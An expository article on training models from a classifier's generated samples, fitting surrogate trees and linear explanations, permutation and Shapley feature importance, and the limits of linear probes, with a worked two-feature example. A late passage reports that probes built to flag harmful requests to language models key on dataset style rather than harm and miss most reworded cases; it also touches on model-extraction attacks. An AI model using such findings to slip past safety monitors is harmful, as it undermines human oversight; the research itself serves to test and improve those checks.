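| Experiment | Training images | Target for each image | Source of the information | Accuracy on full real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, fixed targets | Altered photographs | One wrong label | Faint patterns in the pixels | 43.7% |
| Nakkiran | Altered photographs | One wrong label | Visible content, which pointed to the wrong class | 2.8% |
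| Carter and colleagues | Selected 5% of pixels | One correct label | The pixels and probably their selection | 21% to 42% |
| Wallace, clothing | Clothing pictures | One label from a digit classifier | The labels | 91.0% |
| Kitkana and Arora | Random noise | Three spare outputs | The outputs, combined with shared starting weights | 55.3% |

Wallace's clothing pictures were unrelated to the digit classifier, so everything the new network learned about digits came from the labels. A generated sample with one hard label is different because someone chooses the label before the search begins. The label alone therefore contains no information about the classifier, and anything a new model can learn must be in the pixels the search produced.

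When the classifier is nearly certain, keeping its full outputs may add little unless they are stored as raw logits or computed at a high temperature. Initialization can also help, but only if the new model has the same design and starting weights as the classifier.

Whether the pixels contain useful patterns depends on how the search is done. Ilyas and colleagues made small changes to real photographs with an ordinary gradient search and found patterns that help classify real photographs. Yin and colleagues also used an ordinary search, but they started from noise and raised only the class score, and the resulting samples taught a new network almost nothing about real images.

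Testing a pattern on a separately trained network gives some indication of whether a new network can learn something useful from it, since the patterns that new networks learned most from also tended to fool other networks. This is a better guide than human inspection or the original classifier's confidence. Both useful and useless patterns can be invisible to people, and the original classifier was almost equally easy to fool with either kind.

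The most direct test of synthetic data is to train a new model on it and measure the model's accuracy on real data. Testing the model on more generated samples can be badly misleading, because the same classifier shaped both the training and the test images. The model can score highly by learning patterns specific to that classifier, as the networks trained on selected pixels may have done.

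## Simple models fitted to a classifier's generated samples

A very simple model can agree with a classifier on nearly every generated sample and still be useless on real data. People usually fit such models to understand a network, unlike the neural students, which are meant to replace one. A network may have millions of weights, while a linear model has one per feature, a centroid is the average of a class's examples, and a small decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions. *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017) proposes training a tree to imitate the network's outputs instead of trying to work out what individual hidden units do.

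Decision trees normally need a lot of data, but a network can label as many generated inputs as needed. The usual measure of success is fidelity, or how often the simple model gives the same label as the network. Like accuracy, fidelity depends on the inputs used to measure it.

### A worked example with two features

Suppose the real data have two features and two equally common classes. The first feature, x₁, is normally distributed around +1 in the positive class and around −1 in the negative class, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second, x₂, is close to 0 in both classes, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and carries no information about the class. The network's logit for the positive class is

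z = 4x₁ + 6x₂

Training barely changes the weight on x₂ because x₂ hardly varies. This weight does almost no harm on real data, where 6x₂ typically changes the logit by 0.06, while 4x₁ is usually between 2 and 6 in size. The network labels 97.7% of real examples correctly.

Now generate samples from the network:

1. Draw a starting point, with both features normally distributed around 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3.
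2. For a positive sample, move along the gradient, (4, 6), until the logit is 5, which is a confidence of 99.3%.
3. For a negative sample, move the opposite way until the logit is −5.

About 1% of starting points are already past their target, and these move back to it.

Moving t times the gradient from (0, 0) leads to (4t, 6t), where the logit is 16t + 36t = 52t. The logit reaches 5 when t is 0.096, at the point (0.385, 0.577). The search has moved x₂ 1.5 times as far as x₁, and x₂ is about 58 standard deviations from its average in the real data.

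Other starting points end up elsewhere on the line 4x₁ + 6x₂ = 5. The search removes all variation along the gradient but keeps the starting noise along the line, whose direction is (0.832, −0.555). The samples therefore have standard deviations of 0.3 × 0.832 = 0.250 in x₁ and 0.3 × 0.555 = 0.166 in x₂. The positive samples centre on (0.385, 0.577) and the negative ones on (−0.385, −0.577).

A one-feature rule labels a point by the sign of a single feature. For x₂, the centre of each class is 0.577/0.166 = 3.47 standard deviations from zero, so the rule labels 99.97% of the samples correctly. For x₁, the distance is 0.385/0.250 = 1.54 standard deviations, so the rule labels 93.8% correctly.

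| Simple model | Correct on generated samples | Correct on real data |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of x₁ | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Sign of x₂ | 99.97% | 50% |
| Nearest centroid | 100% | 97.7% |
| Linear fit to both features | 100% | 97.7% |

A tree with one split will use x₂, because x₂ separates the generated samples better. It would score 99.97% on held-out generated samples but do no better than guessing on real data. Two further splits, at x₁ = −0.9 and x₁ = 0.9, would fix the remaining errors and raise accuracy on real data to 79%. But they improve the fit to the generated samples by only 0.03 percentage points, so most methods for keeping trees small would remove them.

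The linear fit works because every sample has a logit of exactly 5 or −5. If the labels are +1 and −1, the function 0.8x₁ + 1.2x₂ reproduces every label exactly, and multiplying its coefficients by 5 gives the network's weights. The fit needs both features because neither can reproduce the labels alone. Assigning each sample to the nearer centroid also works, because the line between the centroids is parallel to the gradient.

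So the samples contain all the information needed to copy this network, and the one-split tree fails because it can't represent that information. A linear fit isn't guaranteed to copy a deep network, whose slopes vary across inputs.

Even the successful fits are easy to misread. The linear model gives x₂ more weight than x₁, which matches the network's formula but not its behaviour on real data, where x₂ barely changes. A typical positive example in the real data is (1, 0), but the positive centroid is (0.385, 0.577).

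### How tree-extraction methods choose their queries

Methods for extracting trees mostly avoid this problem by choosing queries that resemble the training data. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presents an early one, TREPAN. In ordinary tree learning, each split divides the training examples, so the splits near the bottom of a tree are based on very few. To address this, TREPAN generates extra inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path to a split, uses the network to label them, and considers at least 1,000 examples before choosing the split.

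The method draws each feature separately from its distribution in the training data. This works in the two-feature example because x₁ and x₂ are unrelated. Queries would keep x₂ near 0, and the tree would split on x₁.

Craven and Shavlik tested trees with at most 15 splits and measured both accuracy and fidelity on real test examples. C4.5 is a standard algorithm that learns a tree directly from the training data.

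| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (a type of DNA sequence) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were also smaller, averaging 10 splits on protein-coding DNA compared with 155 for C4.5's. Part of the gain in accuracy might come from TREPAN's more flexible splits, which can test whether at least two of three conditions hold, for example. But another algorithm with such splits, trained on the original data, was also less accurate than TREPAN on every task. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of the extra queries from that of replacing the training labels with the network's. On promoters, the tree matched the true labels more often than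 it matched the network's predictions.

Drawing features separately produces unrealistic examples when the features are related. If two features are nearly equal in every real example, TREPAN will often pair a high value of one with a low value of the other, and may use up splits on how the network classifies such pairs.

*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) partly solves this by fitting a mixture of bell curves to the training inputs and drawing queries from it. The features are independent within each curve, but several curves placed along a diagonal can follow a relationship between two features. The method samples directly from the part of the mixture that reaches a given split in the tree. The older born-again trees method draws from the whole distribution and discards whatever doesn't reach the split, so few queries remain deep in the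 tree.

Bastani and colleagues' trees had higher fidelity on real test data than CART, a standard tree algorithm, in all 12 comparisons, by margins that ranged from slight to large. For a random forest (an average of many trees) that predicted prostate cancer, their tree scored 0.900 and CART's scored 0.818, where 1 is perfect agreement. Their trees were also more stable than born-again trees. When they extracted ten trees from the same diabetes model with 2,000 queries per split, two trees had the same split in 52% of positions, compared with 22% for born-again trees.

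They reason that if a tree approximates a model well, it mirrors the model's computation. But a tree can agree with a model on test data without doing so. In the two-feature example, a tree that uses only the sign of x₁ would agree with the network on about 99.9% of real examples but would not show the network's weight on x₂. High fidelity also doesn't mean that the original model is good enough to be worth explaining. The diabetes forest's own predictions scored only 0.24 on the same kind of scale.

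### Linear models around a single input

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, explains one prediction at a time. It makes many altered copies of an input, runs them through the model and fits a small linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the original.

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, argue that such local methods don't suffer from extrapolation, although they can miss a threshold that lies away from all the observed data. But a small change to a real example can still move it off the data manifold. Suppose we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to both features of a real example from the two-feature data. x₂ then accounts for 36/(16 + 36), or 69%, of the logit's variation, so a surrogate limited to one feature would use x₂. If the noise instead matches each feature's real spread within a class, 0.5 for x₁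 and 0.01 for x₂, x₁ accounts for 99.9% of the variation. For images, LIME usually hides patches of the picture, and a photograph with blank patches may be far from anything in the training data.

### Shuffling one feature at a time

A common way to measure a feature's importance is to shuffle its values among the examples and see how much the model's error rises. In a linear model, shuffling a feature with weight β changes the output by a mean square of 2β² times the feature's variance. In the two-feature example this is 40 for x₁ and 0.007 for x₂, which ranks them correctly. Shuffling works here for the same reason as TREPAN's queries, and it has the same weakness when features are related. In Hooker and Mentch's example, a model uses both sex and pregnancy, and shuffling creates examples of pregnant men.

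One test of this used simulated data with ten features and a known formula. The first five features had equal weight, and the first two had a correlation of either 0 or 0.9. When the correlation was 0, linear models, neural networks and random forests all ranked the features correctly. When it was 0.9, the linear models still did, but the neural networks and forests ranked the two correlated features above the other three of equal weight, and often above a feature whose true weight was 20% larger.

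A smaller simulation shows how this happens. The outcome depended only on feature A, but feature B had a correlation of 0.9 with A, so the data lay along a diagonal and left two corners of the square empty. In the corner where A is high and B is low, some of a forest's trees average nearby examples with high A, and others average examples with low B, so the forest's prediction there depends on B even though the outcome doesn't. Shuffling B moves many points into these corners, which makes B look important. Neural networks had a different problem. A hundred of them, trained on similar data, disagreed much more in the corners than near the diagonal.

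Hooker and Mentch recommend shuffling a feature only among plausible values, or retraining the model without it. On hourly bicycle rental data, temperature ranked as important under ordinary shuffling but quite unimportant when they shuffled it and retrained the forest. Extrapolation may not explain the whole difference, because a retrained forest can use other features, such as the season, in place of temperature. Retraining therefore measures only what temperature adds to those features.

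Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, show how large the errors can get on a dataset of Boston house prices. They measure a feature's importance by how much the model's mean squared error rises when the feature is shuffled. In a linear regression that included products of pairs of features, ordinary shuffling gave a land-zoning feature an importance of about 220. Their alternative predicts each feature from the others, shuffles only the part that the prediction misses, and keeps the results within the feature's observed range. This cut the importance to 0.72. The variance of the prices was only 84, so ordinary shuffling had made the model's predictions much worse than guessing the average price every time.

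A second correction, which uses artificial copies of the features called knockoffs, reduced the same figure only to 54. The first method is provably correct only when the features have a particular kind of joint distribution, so the true value may not be 0.72 either. Ordinary shuffling affected the random forest much less. A forest averages prices from its training data, so its predictions stay within the range of those prices, whereas products of features can become very large for an unusual pair of values.

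### Shapley values on and off the manifold

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its players. To explain a prediction, the method starts with all the features hidden and reveals them one at a time. A feature's share is the average change in the model's output when it is revealed, over all possible orders. A model can't run with features missing, so the usual implementation replaces the hidden features with values from a randomly chosen example. With MNIST, the resulting input combines some pixels from one image of a digit with the remaining pixels from another.

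Borgonovo and colleagues examined these combinations for one Boston house worth $8,800, for which the linear regression predicted $6,000. The prediction for one of the combined inputs was about minus one million dollars, and the property-tax feature received a share of +$448,000.

In *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) propose filling in the hidden features only with values that are plausible given the visible ones. They tested this on simulated data where the right explanation was known. The data had 20 features that normally agreed, apart from a little noise, but in 1% of examples the first five contradicted the rest. An isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, identified all of these outliers, and the correct explanation was always those five features.

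The usual method failed to rank those five highest for a quarter of the least noisy outliers and two thirds of the noisiest. It failed because combining an ordinary example with another often creates an outlier, which raised the detector's output for reasons unrelated to the example in question. Restricting the values to the data manifold made these errors much rarer.

The usual and on-manifold Shapley values can also lead to different conclusions about whether a model uses a sensitive feature. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict from census data whether someone earned over $50,000, then adjusted it to depend less on sex. The adjusted network gave the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data, but the usual Shapley value for sex fell to zero, while the on-manifold value stayed similar.

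Frye and colleagues conclude that the usual method can hide a model's dependence on sex. Whether it does depends on what someone wants to know. If a model infers sex from other features, changing only the recorded sex won't change its prediction, so a value of zero is correct in that sense. The on-manifold value measures how much information sex carries about the prediction, so it can be high for a feature that the model doesn't use. Computing it also requires a second model, which estimates which feature values are plausible together and can be wrong.

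### When unrealistic queries are right

Off-manifold queries are the right choice for copying the network's function everywhere. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) studies attackers who try to copy a model but know nothing about its training data. These attackers can use methods from active learning, in which a learning algorithm chooses which inputs to have labelled, including inputs it generates itself.

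Such queries can also measure a weight much more precisely. Suppose the two-feature network outputs its logit rounded to two decimal places. Comparing the logits at x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 0.01, which are both realistic values, could give a weight on x₂ that is off by as much as 1. Comparing them at x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1 gives the weight to within 0.01.

Someone worried about attacks needs this information, because lowering x₂ by 1 lowers the logit by 6, which is enough to flip the predicted label of 84% of the real positive examples. This weakness would be visible in the tree that is useless on real data, but not in a tree fitted to realistic queries, which would split on x₁.

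The choice of queries matters most when the simple model can't match the network exactly. A linear model can copy the two-feature network perfectly from almost any set of queries, but a one-split tree has to disagree with the network on some inputs, and the query distribution determines which ones. Unrealistic queries are therefore a poor basis for a small tree used to explain decisions about real cases.

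### Probes that miss their concept

A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that researchers fit to a network's internal activations to detect a concept such as "horse". The network's inputs are often real, but a high score can still be misleading if the probe relies on something that merely accompanies the concept.

*Probing the Probes* tested this with 148 kinds of object and a ResNet-50. The researchers trained an ordinary probe for each object, collected photographs that it wrongly identified as containing the object, and trained a second probe to pick out photographs like these. The second probes' training data contained no examples of the objects, but they still detected them with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing.

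The researchers also pasted the objects onto unrelated backgrounds. Besides ordinary linear classifiers, they tried probes fitted to the object's outline and probes that use the difference between the centroids of photographs with and without the object.

| Type of probe | Original photographs | Backgrounds replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% |
| Difference between centroids | 80.4% | 53.5% |
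| Fitted to the object's outline | 63.3% | 59.0% |

Most of the drop probably comes from reliance on backgrounds, since the outline probes lost only about four points on the same images. Some of it may be due to the pasted images looking unnatural.

Probes on language models have failed in a similar way. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on requests from the same collections as the training data, but they detected only between 0% and 43% of the requests in two new collections of harmful requests. A simple classifier based on word counts did about as well as the probes on the original collections. By itself, this shows that the task was easy, but not that the probes relied on word counts too.

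In a more informative test, the researchers made harmful requests harmless while changing the wording as little as possible, for example by replacing "bomb" with "bread" in a request for instructions. The probes correctly accepted only 8% to 37% of these. When the researchers rephrased some of the harmless versions, the probes accepted 83% to 100% of them. The probes had evidently learned to detect the style of the harmful collections more than the harm itself.

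A probe can succeed even on an untrained network. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) generated inputs from two hidden numbers and passed them through a network with random weights. With about 100 units, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly, because that many varied features can be combined to match almost any smooth target.

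They then probed DINOv3, a large image model, for the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes. The probe accounted for 88% of the variation in the positions, but the positions accounted for only 18% of the variation in the model's features. The probe therefore leaves out most of what the features contain, though this doesn't make it wrong, since a general-purpose model has to represent much besides position. For a related set of features, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 when Kutluozen and colleagues tested the probe on scenes drawn in another style.

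*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) tested linear probes on the middle layers of two small language models. Each probe detected its own concept almost perfectly but performed at chance on unrelated ones. This rules out confusion with the other concepts in the test, but the probes could still confuse their concepts with untested patterns.
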